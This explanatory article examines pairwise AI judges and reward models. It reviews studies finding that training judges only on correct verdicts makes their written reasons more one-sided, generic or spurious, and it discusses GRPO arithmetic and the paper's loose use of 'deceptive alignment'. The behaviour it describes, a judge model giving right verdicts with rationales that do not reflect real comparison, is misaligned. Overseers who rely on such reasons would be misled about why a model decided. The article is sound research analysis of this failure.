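# Decide first, justify later: one-sided comparison in AI evaluators and human judges

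## What does a pairwise judge do, and when has it really compared?

Pairwise comparison measures quality without giving each item a score. A judge looks at two items and picks the better one, and enough of these choices can rank a whole set. Developers of AI chatbots rely on this method because many requests have no single correct answer to check against. For example, most readers can pick the better of two poems, even though nobody could write down the correct poem in advance.

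A pairwise judge is a person or a model that sees two answers to the same request and says which is better. The judge's choice (A, B or, if the rules allow, a tie) is the verdict. The rationale is the judge's written reasons for the verdict, whether they come before or after it. A judge can reach the right verdict and still write a rationale that only praises the winner. Language models can do this much more often after training that rewards only the verdict. People have a related habit called predecisional distortion, in which they interpret new information as favouring whichever option is ahead before they have chosen one.

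### Where preference labels come from

Training or testing a judge requires preference labels, which record someone's decision about which answer in each pair is better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a careful way to produce them. The team took real user prompts, collected answers from two different models, and showed each pair to three to five annotators. Each annotator scored the pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with zero excluded, and wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words. The team dropped any pair if an annotator said neither answer was valid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three scores that agreed best, dropped the pair if those scores were more than two points apart, and rounded their average. Some averages rounded to zero. The team included these ties in its released dataset of over 40,000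 pairs but didn't train its own models on them.

Public voting is cheaper. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a website where a user asks two anonymous models the same question and votes for the better reply. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the same kind of vote for 6,858 pairs of AI-built websites, again with ties removed. These votes come without reasons. The more carefully built datasets do include annotators' justifications, but a judge trained only on the labels is not rewarded for matching them.

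### From two answers to a ranking or a reward

Zheng and colleagues also tested language models as judges and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe verdicts with two options, three options including a tie, and four options that divide ties into "both good" and "both bad".

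Some judges give no reasons at all. A scalar reward model, the older type, outputs one number per answer. A generative reward model is a language model that developers train to write a rationale and a verdict, and whose verdict then serves as a reward in training other models. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, put the procedure in two steps. Given a request *x* and answers *y*ₐ and *y*ᵦ, the model 𝓡 writes a text *o*, and a fixed rule *f* then picks the verdict out of that text:

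*o* ~ 𝓡(· | *x*, *y*ₐ, *y*ᵦ),  verdict = *f*(*o*)

The rule *f* uses only the few characters that state the winner. The training prompt in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires the judge to list its reasons from most to least important and then choose one of five verdicts, from "A significantly favored" through a tie to "B significantly favored". The software would accept the verdict even if the list were nonsense.

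To rank models, evaluators often collect many verdicts comparing each model with one fixed baseline, then count how often the judge prefers the model. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports a trial with 12 systems, 24 questions and four judges, with each pair shown in both orders. A single judge reached a reliability of 0.93, where 1 would mean a perfectly repeatable result. Without the weaker systems from 2023, reliability fell to about 0.86, as expected when the remaining systems are closer in quality.

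Training also uses verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model under training, called the policy, writes answers, a judge evaluates them, and the training procedure makes the favoured kinds of answer more likely. Comparing every answer with every other soon takes many comparisons: 16 answers to one prompt make 120 pairs. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an NVIDIA model, arranges the 16 in a circle and compares each with its neighbours. That takes 16 comparisons, and each answer's basic reward is its average score from the two it appears in. The report's successor, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), compares each answer with a fixed one from another company's model. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) includes a variant that picks one of the policy's own answers at random and compares all the others with it. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) uses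 the simplest rule: the policy's reward is 1 if the judge rates its answer at least as good as a reference answer, and 0 if worse. Training can also use verdicts directly, without turning them into rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the judge orders two of the policy's answers, and direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from ordered pairs, uses that order.

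Two models therefore learn in succession, and their rewards are easy to confuse. The judge learns first, from preference labels, usually with a reward of 1 for a verdict that matches the label and 0 otherwise. The policy then learns from the judge's verdicts. Outcome-only training scores only the judge's verdict, while rationale supervision also scores the judge's reasons.

Wang, Liu and colleagues break an expert's written reasons into separate points and measure the share that the judge's own reasons recover, which they call rationale consistency. Each of the judge's reasons can match at most one of the expert's. In their worked example, two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both chose the right advertising copy, but o3 recovered three of the expert's four points and o3-mini recovered none. Rationale consistency measures agreement with experts, which is slightly different from comparison,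 because an expert's point can concern only one answer. For example, one of the four points was that answer A used hashtags.

Lai and colleagues start from the verdicts instead. They define spurious correctness as the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose rationale misses the real reason for the preference. If a judge gets 60 pairs right and 15 of those rationales miss the real reason, its spurious correctness is 25%. In their example, someone has frozen during a presentation, and a judge rightly prefers the consoling reply to the clinical one but cites the consoling reply's bullet points as the reason.

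A judge may also favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, a tendency called position bias. A judge that always picked the first answer would score 50% on a balanced test but zero on position-consistent accuracy. *ConsistRM* (2026) defines this measure as crediting a pair only when the judge gives the right verdict in both orders.

### Three rationales for one verdict

Suppose someone asks how to keep basil fresh. Answer A reads, "Stand the stems in a glass of water on the counter. Cold turns the leaves black." Answer B reads, "Wrap it in a damp paper towel and put it in the fridge. It will keep for a week." A is better because cold damages basil, and three judges all pick A.

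The first judge writes: "Answer A is clear and practical. It tells the user exactly what to do with the stems, and it even explains why." A reader can check this against A, and it is accurate. But if B gave the same advice as A and also told the user to trim the stems and change the water every two days, B would be the better answer and the judge's rationale would still be true. This is single-sided praise, which commends one answer without comparing it with the other.

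The second judge writes, "Answer A is more accurate and more helpful than Answer B, whose advice has some problems." This does mention both answers, and the grammar is comparative, but it doesn't say which advice has problems or what they are, so the reader can't check it. A judge could write the same sentence about almost any pair of answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues have separate labels for faults of this sort, including "generic correctness", for a claim that one answer is more correct without any evidence, and "unfalsifiable", for a reason that nobody could confirm or refute from the two texts.

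The third judge writes: "A keeps the basil 'on the counter' and warns that cold blackens the leaves. B says to 'put it in the fridge', which causes that damage. Both keep the herb moist, so the temperature decides it." The reader can find the first quotation in A and the second in B, and can look up what cold does to basil. Unlike the other two rationales, this one would be false if B had said anything else about temperature.

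*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a format in which the judge records each difference as four items: the aspect on which the answers differ, a quotation from A, a quotation from B, and a label saying whether the difference is material. Facts, sound reasoning and explicit instructions count as material, but length and decoration count only if the user asked for them. Chen and colleagues discarded training examples whose quotations did not appear word for word in the answers. In the basil case, the storage temperature would be material and the slightly greater length of B would not.

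A comparison can be spread over several sentences, which affects any count of one-sided reasons. "A keeps the basil at room temperature" is one-sided on its own, but it is half of a comparison when followed by "B chills it, which blackens the leaves". The two answers also don't have to share a prompt. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, have a judge score each answer separately against one list of criteria drawn from the request, and only then compare the scores. Small models judging this way had higher average accuracy than larger judges that read both answers side by side. *EigenBench* (2025) combines the two approaches by having the judge reflect on each answer alone and then showing it both answers with both reflections. In both designs, the judge asks the same question of each answer.

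Even the third rationale, which states a comparison that readers can check, could have come from a judge that had already settled on A for some other reason.

### Why praise of one answer often picks the winner

Verdicts justified by single-sided praise are often right, even if that praise ignores half the evidence. For example, suppose answer A is worth 8 out of 10, and B is equally likely to be worth any whole number from 1 to 10. A wins if B is worth 1 to 7, ties if B is worth 8, and loses if B is worth 9 or 10. A judge who reads only A and declares it the winner is therefore right 70% of the time.

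If the judge now knows that B is worth 7, 8 or 9, again with equal chances, A is equally likely to win, tie or lose. The same fact about A leaves the result even.

The calculation extends to a judge who never reads B at all. Let both answers range over 1 to 10, and let the judge pick A whenever A is worth 6 or more, and B otherwise. Leaving ties aside, there are 90 possible pairings, and this judge gets 70 of them right, or 78%. Nearly all the trouble lies in the close ones:

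| Difference in worth between A and B | Correct verdicts from reading A alone |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 56% |
| 2 points | 63% |
| 3 points | 71% |
| 4 points | 83% |
| 5 points or more | 100% |

This judge would look competent on a test set full of pairs in which one item is much better than the other. Removing ties from a dataset also makes the judge look better, because a tie is the only case where naming either winner is always wrong.

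Real judges show a similar drop in accuracy on harder pairs, though for more than one reason. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on ordinary chat pairs and on a harder set with subtle differences. Without reasoning first, it got 95% of the ordinary pairs right and 60% of the hard ones, where guessing would get 50%. Reasoning first barely changed the ordinary score (96%) but raised the hard one to 79%. We can't tell from these figures whether the model had been looking at only one answer, because hard pairs can also mislead a judge who reads both, for instance when the worse answer has the better style.

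*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) provides more direct evidence for the value of comparing. A judge that scored answers one at a time from 0 to 100 used only about 20 different scores and tied 67% of pairs. The study then asked GPT-5 directly which answer was better in 3,662 tied pairs where the reference standard preferred one. GPT-5 named a winner in 98% of them, and its overall accuracy was 78.5%. Some of those pairs may have tied only because the scores were coarse, but direct comparison still recovered a good deal of information that separate scoring had lost.

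### When one fact is enough

A judge can sometimes rightly stop early. If the user asked for a reply in French, and A is in English while B is in French, A's other merits hardly matter. A judge prompt in *CDRRM* (2026) separates hard rules like this one, which are explicit, objective and verifiable, from principles, which are optional and subjective. Liu and Wang build the priority of hard rules into their score by giving a full point for each hard rule an answer meets and at most 100/101 of a point for all the principles together. An answer that meets three hard rules but fails every principle therefore scores 3 and beats one that meets two hard rules and fully satisfies every principle, which scores about 2.99.

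The proviso about B is essential. The fact that A is in English decides the pair only because the judge also knows that B follows the language rule. If B is in English too, both answers break the rule and the judge has to look at everything else. Similarly, when a sum has one correct result, finding that A has it decides the pair only once the judge has seen that B gives a different figure.

That second fact can be easy to get, but the judge does have to get it. In the advertising example from Wang, Liu and colleagues, the user had set a limit of 100, which the expert read as characters. The expert found that A was over the limit and B was under it, as did o3. The smaller o3-mini also cited the limit, but its evidence was that B had the heading "Under 100 Characters" while A didn't mention length.

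## What happened when judges were trained only to pick the right winner?

In February 2026 Wang and colleagues, the team from Alibaba's Qwen group and Fudan University that compared o3 with o3-mini, published an experiment that trained the same starting model as a judge in two ways. One version was rewarded only for the right verdict. The other also had to give reasons that matched an expert's. Both learned to pick winners about equally well, but their reasons changed in opposite directions during training. Single-sided praise made up 18% of the model's reasons before training and 62% after training on verdicts alone.

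### Scoring the reasons

To score reasons as well as verdicts, Wang and colleagues used the justifications that HelpSteer3's annotators had already written in ordinary prose. They took 250 pairs from each of the dataset's four areas (code, science and mathematics, general conversation, and multilingual chat) and had GPT-5 split each justification into separate points and keep only the concrete faults. They then selected pairs with three to seven points, 4.37 on average, and inspected 93 random cases by hand. For a second test, they collected 350 creative-writing pairs from a different group of annotators and kept the 207 on which all three annotators agreed.

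In the tests, each judge had to list the same number of reasons, such as its top five. A grading model then compared the judge's list with the expert's. It gave 1 for a full match, 0 for a miss or a vague gesture at the problem, and 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 for something in between. The rule of one expert point per reason kept a judge from covering the whole list with one broad remark. If *S*ₖ is the highest total that any matching under this rule gives for pair *k*, and *n*ₖ is the number of expert points for that pair, then over *N* pairs

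rationale consistency = (1/*N*) Σₖ (*S*ₖ / *n*ₖ)

One of the paper's examples is a request for a story in which characters from the manga *Naruto* reach another planet. The expert made three points against answer A: two of its characters are called Hinata, a romance leaves little room for exploration, and the planet is barely described. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, rightly preferred B. One of its reasons was "Response A has a Hinata dragon", which is close to the first point but doesn't mention that two characters share the name, and the grader gave it 0.25. Another reason, "Response B has a better plot", scored 0. The model's score for the pair was therefore 0.25 / 3, or 8.3%. A version of DeepSeek-R1 also chose B, named all three faults and scored 100%.

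In the advertising example, o3's score of 75% included credit for conceding that A was better on one of the user's requests. o3-mini scored 0%, although two of its three reasons printed in the paper mention both answers. A judge can therefore compare two answers and still miss every point the expert made. Low rationale consistency and praising only one answer are different faults, although one can cause the other.

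Wang and colleagues scored 19 models this way, most of them leading models of 2025. The models' verdict accuracy differed by no more than about six percentage points, while their rationale consistency ranged from about 0.2 to about 0.4. The choice of grader made little difference, as scores from a Qwen model and from DeepSeek-R1 agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.983). The judges also ranked similarly on the creative-writing set (rank correlation 0.85).

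The ceiling of 0.4 is harder to interpret, because a judge may give a sound reason that the expert never wrote down. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of one expert's points a second expert would recover. If the second expert would recover only half, 0.4 is quite good.

### Right verdicts, worse reasons

The team used group relative policy optimisation to train two Qwen3 models as judges, one with 14 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. For each pair, the judge wrote eight separate judgments, and the training made those that scored above the average for the eight more likely.

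The reward for verdicts rose along nearly the same curve whether or not the judge was also rewarded for its reasons. The score for reasons fell steadily in the judge rewarded only for verdicts, and ended about 24% below that of the judge rewarded for both.

Tests after training showed the same decline. On the HelpSteer3 pairs, the outcome-only judge's rationale consistency fell from 0.2505 before training to 0.2108. On creative writing, which was new to it, the score fell 30%, from 0.2385 to 0.1677. DeepSeek-R1 graded these tests, whereas a Qwen model had graded the reasons during training, so the gap between the two judges doesn't come from training one of them on the test grader's scores.

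On HelpSteer3, training on verdicts made the judge miss slightly more of what the experts saw. The experts gave a little over four points per pair, and the judge recovered about 1.1 of them before training and about 0.9 after. It was already missing most of them before training.

The kind of reason it gave changed much more. Wang and colleagues sorted reasons into three types. An evidence-grounded reason points to something specific, such as where an error occurs. A criterion-grounded reason sounds professional but doesn't locate the problem, as in "the code has a logical error". A generic or style reason could apply to almost anything, as in "Response B is more detailed." With outcome-only training, evidence-grounded reasons fell from 93.6% to 45.4% of the total, while criterion-grounded reasons rose from 4.8% to 32.7% and generic ones from under 2% to 21.8%.

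### Seven flaw tags

To see what had gone wrong in individual reasons, the team defined seven flaws and had DeepSeek-R1 tag every item in the judges' lists.

| Flaw | What is wrong with the reason | Before training | After outcome-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style only | Concerns format, length or tone instead of content | 3.8% | 26.2% |
| Generic correctness | Calls one answer more correct without evidence | 1.1% | 12.1% |
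| Generic relevance | Calls one answer more relevant without pointing to any content | 1.1% | 10.2% |
| Single-sided praise | Praises one answer without comparing it with the other | 17.8% | 62.0% |
| Unfalsifiable | Makes a claim that the two answers can neither support nor refute | 2.3% | 21.2% |
| Non sequitur | Draws a conclusion that doesn't follow | under 1% | under 1% |
| Contradiction | Conflicts with another reason in the same list | under 1% | under 1% |

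The figures after training add up to more than 100% because one reason can have several flaws. For instance, "Response B is more engaging" might count as both single-sided and unfalsifiable.

Outcome-only training raised single-sided praise by 44 percentage points, from 17.76% to 61.97%, by far the largest increase. That was about three and a half times its starting rate, while the other four flaws that increased rose to between seven and eleven times theirs. Single-sided praise grew less in proportion because it was already common. More than one in six of the untrained model's reasons praised one answer without mentioning a comparison, but the model hardly ever wrote a reason about style alone or an unsupported claim of correctness. Adding the reward for expert-like reasons reduced single-sided praise to 0.05%.

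If both counts cover the same reasons, single-sided praise without evidence became more common after training. Before training, 93.6% of reasons were evidence-grounded and 17.8% were single-sided. Only 6.4% were ungrounded, so at most 6.4% were single-sided and ungrounded, and at least 11.4% were single-sided and grounded. Most of the early single-sided praise therefore pointed to something definite in the text. After training, 62.0% of reasons were single-sided and only 45.4% were grounded, so at least 16.6% were single-sided and ungrounded.

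### One pair, before and after training

The paper shows the reasons the judge gave at each stage when comparing two answers to one request, which asked for a list of moves for a video-game character called Valencia Inferno. Answer A was complete. Answer B had typos, got the name of the game's setting wrong, formatted its lists inconsistently and left out a section on the character's unique abilities.

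Before training, three of the judge's five reasons mentioned both answers. One was that A has the section on unique abilities "while B omits this entirely". The grader matched this reason to one of the expert's three points, which gave the judge a third of the marks.

After outcome-only training, none of the five reasons mentioned both answers. Three praised A for its tidy formatting, its consistent spelling, and having all the required sections, including the one on unique abilities. Two criticised B's typing errors. The judge still cited the unique abilities section and correctly said that A had it, but no longer mentioned that B lacked it. The expert's point was about B's omission, so the grader found no match and the judge scored zero.

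The two main results, a fall in rationale consistency and a rise in single-sided praise, are weaker as separate pieces of evidence than they look. GPT-5 had reduced the experts' comments to lists of faults, and a reason that only praises the winner will seldom match a fault in the loser. The rise in single-sided praise may therefore account for some of the fall in rationale consistency.

The example also shows a problem with tagging each reason separately, as Wang and colleagues did. "Response A maintains consistent spelling accuracy" counts as single-sided praise, but further down the same list, the judge wrote that B misspells "Valencia". Together, the two items compare the answers' spelling, so 62% probably overstates how much of the judge's case was one-sided. The error could also go the other way, because the tag covers only praise. If a judge criticized the losing answer five times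 and never discussed the winner, none of its reasons would count as single-sided praise.

In a second printed case, the one-sided reason was false. The user wanted to stop futurize, a tool for updating old Python code, from adding certain lines. According to the experts, the option that answer A recommended doesn't exist. The outcome-only judge praised A for using the correct option, and for its organisation and foresight. Training didn't introduce that mistake, since the untrained model had also treated A's option as real. But the untrained model had also noted that answer B never verified its own option, which matched one of the experts' points, and the trained judge left that out.

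### What the tags can't show

Wang and colleagues concluded in their February preprint that "the model often decides the winner first and then praises it". They inferred this from the rise in single-sided praise in the judge's written reasons. The judge's instructions were to list its reasons first and give its verdict last, so it would have made any earlier decision before or while writing the list, without showing it. But a judge that read both answers closely, compared them to reach its verdict, and then wrote down only the winner's merits would produce a list with the same tags.

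Wang and colleagues are more careful on this point in the version they published in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. They dropped the remark about deciding first and moved the tags to an appendix, where they write that the model learns to make one-sided arguments, which the counts do support.

Both versions use "deceptive alignment" to mean a right verdict with wrong reasons. In AI safety, the phrase usually means that a model has its own goals and behaves well during training to hide them. The experiment doesn't test for hidden goals. The judge's reasons got worse when it received no reward for good ones, which can happen without any intent to deceive.

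Wang and colleagues used another grader to check the matching of reasons, but they report no human check of DeepSeek-R1's flaw tags. R1 can misread a pair of answers badly. In one of their examples, a user insists that Margaret Thatcher hypnotised a minister. R1, acting as a judge, preferred the answer that the experts had rejected and praised speculation that they had marked as unsupported. However, telling whether a sentence compares two answers is much easier than checking a historical claim, and R1 tagged the reasons from both before and after training. A constant error rate would distort both figures but would not produce a jump from 18% to 62%, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

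### Did other judges drift too?

Lai and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company StepFun, ran a similar experiment the same month, with mixed results. They measured spurious correctness, the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose rationale misses the real reason.

To check whether a judge's rationale had missed the real reason for a preference, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a reference explanation for each pair of answers. Gemini identified the factors that decided the preference, looked for them in the rationale, and passed or failed it. For example, a rationale that called one answer "more detailed" would fail if the deciding factor in the reference explanation was a particular error. The researchers compared Gemini's decisions with people's on 53 rationales and found good agreement, with an F1 score of 0.90 (1 is perfect).

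The HelpSteer3 figures have the firmest basis because Gemini wrote the reference explanations for that set by combining the human annotators' comments. The other two test sets, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, contain only labels, so Gemini was told which answer had won and wrote an explanation of why. Rationales on those two sets are therefore judged against explanations that were themselves written after the verdict.

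Lai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on a mixture of chat, code and mathematics pairs, rewarding only the verdict. Spurious correctness changed as follows:

| Test set | 8B judge, before | 8B judge, after | 14B judge, before | 14B judge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 45.8% | 44.6% | 40.0% | 46.9% |
| RewardBench 2 | 24.6% | 25.9% | 20.1% | 29.0% |
| PPE-Preference | 45.2% | 47.4% | 36.9% | 45.7% |

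The 14B judge got worse on all three sets, by seven to nine points, while the 8B judge hardly changed. The larger model may have dropped further because its reasons were better to begin with. After training, the two models were within about three points of each other on every set. With only two models, the larger drop could also be chance.

Spurious correctness is measured only among correct verdicts, so it can rise even when the judge improves overall. On RewardBench 2, training on verdicts raised the 8B judge's verdict accuracy from 82.7% to 89.2%, and raised the share of all pairs on which it had both the right verdict and the right reason from 62.4% to 66.1%. The 14B judge's accuracy barely rose on the same set, and its share of pairs with both right fell from 70.2% to 62.5%.

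Lai and colleagues also measured judges they hadn't trained. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B, a published judge trained with verdict rewards, had a spurious correctness of 59.0%, compared with 40.0% for the untrained Qwen3-14B, although the two models were almost equally accurate (74.7% and 74.1%). This fits the idea that outcome-only training makes a judge's reasons worse, but RRM-32B differs from Qwen3-14B in size and much else, and nobody measured its reasons before training. Two 32B versions of another published judge, RM-R1, had spurious correctness of 50.7% and 32.9%, so the starting model or some other part of the training evidently matters too.

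Stronger models did better, with rates of 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.7% for GPT-5, both in their reasoning modes. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, 5.6%, but it also wrote the reference explanations and graded the rationales, which can only have helped it. Rates were usually lower when models reasoned before answering. The version of the small Qwen3-4B that reasons first scored 34.9%, compared with 44.8% for the version that doesn't. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception, scoring 29.5% with reasoning and 24.9% without.

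None of these figures measures one-sidedness. In the basil example, a judge that wrote "A keeps the stems away from the cold, which would blacken them" might pass without mentioning B, because it names the factor that decides the pair. A judge that carefully compared the two answers' lengths would fail. The work of Lai and colleagues supports the broader finding that rewarding judges for their verdicts can make their reasons worse, at least in one of two models, but it can't confirm the jump in one-sided praise.

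### A study that found hardly any single-sided praise

Sun, Bai and colleagues counted single-sided praise in *Judging the Justification* (October 2026) and found very little. They reported rates for seven kinds of flaw before and after applying their own training method, which scores a judge's reasons without needing an expert's reasons. Single-sided praise fell from 3.6% to 1.7%. Even the starting rate is a fifth of what Wang and colleagues measured in an untrained model, and about a seventeenth of what they measured after outcome-only training.

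The text of the paper doesn't name the model behind the 3.6%. Elsewhere, Sun and colleagues compare their judges with the original Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and with versions of those models that they trained only on verdicts. If the 3.6% comes from an original model, the comparable figure is Wang and colleagues' 17.8%. If it comes from a model trained only on verdicts, the comparable figure is their 62.0%, and the two studies' results differ sharply.

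The most likely explanation for the low rate is the answer format. Sun and colleagues gave the judges a template for comparing answers on criteria such as correctness and completeness. For each criterion, the judge writes an observation about A, an observation about B, and then the winner, explaining why the two observations decide it. The template also encourages the judge to record real strengths in the answer it rejects. A judge that follows these instructions can hardly give a reason that concerns only one answer. Wang and colleagues instead asked for specific reasons in order of importance, without requiring any reason to mention both answers. The baseline judge in the later study probably used the template, in which case its 3.6% mostly shows that it could follow a format.

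Other flaws were far more common in the later study. Before the new training, 35.0% of reasons made generic claims of correctness and 21.5% were non sequiturs, compared with 1.1% and under 1% in Wang and colleagues' untrained model. It would be odd if the model alone explained why the later baseline was so much better at comparing but so much worse on the other flaws. The format, how rationales were divided into reasons, and how the tagger read each definition could all move these rates by tens of percentage points. Rates can be compared before and after training within each study, but a rate from one study is a poor guide to the other.

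Sun and colleagues' paper includes something close to a repeat of the original experiment. They scored their judges' reasons against the expert lists that Wang and colleagues had made, using a measure that also gives credit for putting the expert's points near the top. The base model scored 0.2059, and a version trained only on pairs of judgments in which one verdict was right and the other wrong scored 0.2212. Training centred on verdicts therefore went with slightly better reasons, whereas Wang and colleagues had found worse ones.

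When several sampled judgments had the right verdict, Sun and colleagues trained their judges on the one with the best-supported reasons. The quality of the reasons therefore still had some influence, so this wasn't a clean test of outcome-only training. The training method also differed from that of Wang and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning, in which a judge's own writing can change in any way the reward doesn't penalize. Sun and colleagues had their judges first imitate about 10,000 selected judgments, some of them written by GPT-4o and all of them in the two-sided template, and then learn from about 5,000 ordered pairs. Either the good examples or the short training could have kept the reasons from getting worse.

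## Why would rewarding only the verdict produce one-sided reasons?

Because outcome-only training pays 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, a judge's average reward over many judgments of one pair is

1 × P(right verdict) + 0 × P(wrong verdict) = P(right verdict)

Sun and colleagues start from the result that the reward depends on how often the judge names the right winner, not on the reasons it writes. Suppose two judges each pick the better answer about basil 80% of the time. One quotes what both answers say about temperature, and the other writes that A is clear and practical. Both earn 0.8 on average, so training on this reward does not favor the judge that compares the answers.

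That explains why one-sided reasons aren't penalised, but not why they grew from 18% to 62% of the total in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. A reward that is the same for two kinds of reason favours neither, so the growth needs a further cause, for which there are several candidates.

### Eight judgments of one pair

Wang and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), with a group of eight judgments for each pair. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) calculate each judgment's advantage in the usual way, by subtracting the group's mean reward from the judgment's reward and then dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes judgments with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

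Suppose six of eight judgments name the right winner. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or 0.433, so

- each right judgment gets (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58
- each wrong judgment gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73

If five of the six right judgments only praise the winner and the sixth compares the answers, all six still get +0.58. A judgment that compares the answers carefully but reaches the wrong verdict gets −1.73, the same as a wrong guess.

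Every part of a judgment also gets the same credit. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula, which applies the same advantage, or amount of credit, to every token (a word or piece of a word). The sentence containing the decisive error's identification therefore gets no more credit than the sentence that introduces it.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* that the limits of rewarding only the verdict matter most for subjective requests, where the verdict can depend on which criterion the judge picks. Across 102 judgments, they measured how much the model's word-by-word predictions changed when it was given a human annotator's reason. Words that named or defined a criterion made up 16.7% of the text but accounted for 44.4% of the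 change. The model therefore has most to learn from human reasons at those words, but outcome-only training treats them like any others.

If all eight verdicts on a pair are right, the judge learns nothing from it, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes two ways to avoid dividing by it, adding a small constant or skipping the group, and both leave the judge unchanged. In *JURIST*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate the strength of the learning signal as √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the judge's chance of being right on that pair. The signal is 0.5 when *p* is 50%, about 0.22 when *p* is 95%, and zero when *p* is 100%. A judge that always picks the right winner can therefore give bad reasons every time, and training on that pair won't correct them.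 Yet some rationales in such groups are better than others, and about 3,000 of the 8,000 ordered pairs that Sun and colleagues used in training came from groups in which every verdict was right.

### Why equal rewards aren't enough

Suppose four of the eight judgments are one-sided and four are comparative, and three in each group are right. Each group then receives three advantages of +0.58 and one of −1.73, which cancel out apart from rounding. But if all four one-sided judgments are right and only two of the comparative ones are, the totals become +2.31 for the one-sided judgments and −2.31 for the comparative ones. Under this count, one-sided reasons become more common if they go with the right verdict more often than comparative reasons do on the same pair.

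A result about the end point of training leads to a similar conclusion. Training often includes a penalty, called a KL penalty, for drifting away from the starting model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible model under such a penalty:

π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · exp(*R*(*y*) / β)

Here π₀(*y*) is the starting model's probability of writing the text *y*, *R*(*y*) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Two rationales that end in the same verdict get the same reward, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the starting model.

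This limits how much filtering out wrong verdicts can raise the one-sided share. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time on some pair, and 18% of its judgments are one-sided. Even if every one-sided judgment is right, removing all the wrong judgments raises the one-sided share only to 18/75, or 24%, well short of 62%. Real training doesn't settle at this ideal end point, and habits learned on one pair carry over to others, so the verdict reward could still be driving the growth, but something else would have to contribute.

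The KL penalty does little to prevent such a shift. As *ARMOR* (2026) explains, the penalty is high when a model writes things that the starting model would rarely have written, and low when it merely stops writing some of the things that the starting model often wrote. A model can therefore collapse onto a shortcut that the starting model already used, such as single-sided praise, with only a small penalty.

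One proposed mechanism works even when all successes earn the same reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ordinary reward training makes common successes more common because the model produces them more often, so they receive more of the updates. In their theorem, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ, where *p* is an outcome's probability and *a* its advantage. If both have the same positive advantage, the ratio shifts further toward the more probable outcome. On a test grid with several equally good goals, a model trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one of them.

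Self-reinforcement is a poor explanation for the rise in single-sided praise, because it predicts that the most common style will win. Before training, most of the judge's reasons pointed to specific evidence, and relatively few were single-sided. The theorem also treats each outcome as a single choice, but a judge writes its reasons before its verdict. If both styles lead to the right verdict equally often, the pushes on a rationale's opening words cancel, as they did in the count above. Self-reinforcement might speed up an existing shift to one-sided reasons, but it probably didn't start one. Nobody has tested self-reinforcement in judges.

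Outcome-only training tends to make a model's text less varied, and Hong and colleagues argue that this narrows the range of criteria a judge tries. That could make bad habits harder to escape, though one can't predict from this which habits will take over.

### Does careful checking cost too much?

Wang and colleagues propose that the judge stops doing laborious checks because easier cues earn about the same reward. This explanation combines two claims, that checking adds little to the reward and that it takes extra work.

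There is good evidence that a right verdict is a poor guide to the quality of the reasons behind it. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared models' critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3 pairs. When the verdict was right, the critique was still flawed 26.1% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a small version of RM-R1. This mismatch was extremely rare on mathematics problems. Bad reasoning seldom produces the right number, whereas a random choice between two answers is right half the time. In one of their examples, a judge compares two answers on the causes of the French Revolution. It calls both factually correct and picks A for its structure and its "comprehensive approach". The human critic also preferred A, but because B contained historical errors. Training that rewards only the verdict would give the judge full reward even though it missed those errors.

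The same study found that wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. Suppose that four of eight judgments are right with sound critiques, two are right with flawed critiques, and two are wrong with flawed critiques. The sound critiques then receive +2.31 in total and the flawed ones −2.31. On these figures, outcome-only training should *improve* a judge's reasons, so it is puzzling that it would make them one-sided.

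Sound critiques and right verdicts may be linked across pairs but not within them. Easy pairs could produce both, and hard pairs could produce neither. GRPO only compares judgments of the same pair, so this link would give sound critiques no advantage. Anyone with the sampled judgments could check this by counting how often grounded and one-sided judgments of the *same* pair reach the right verdict.

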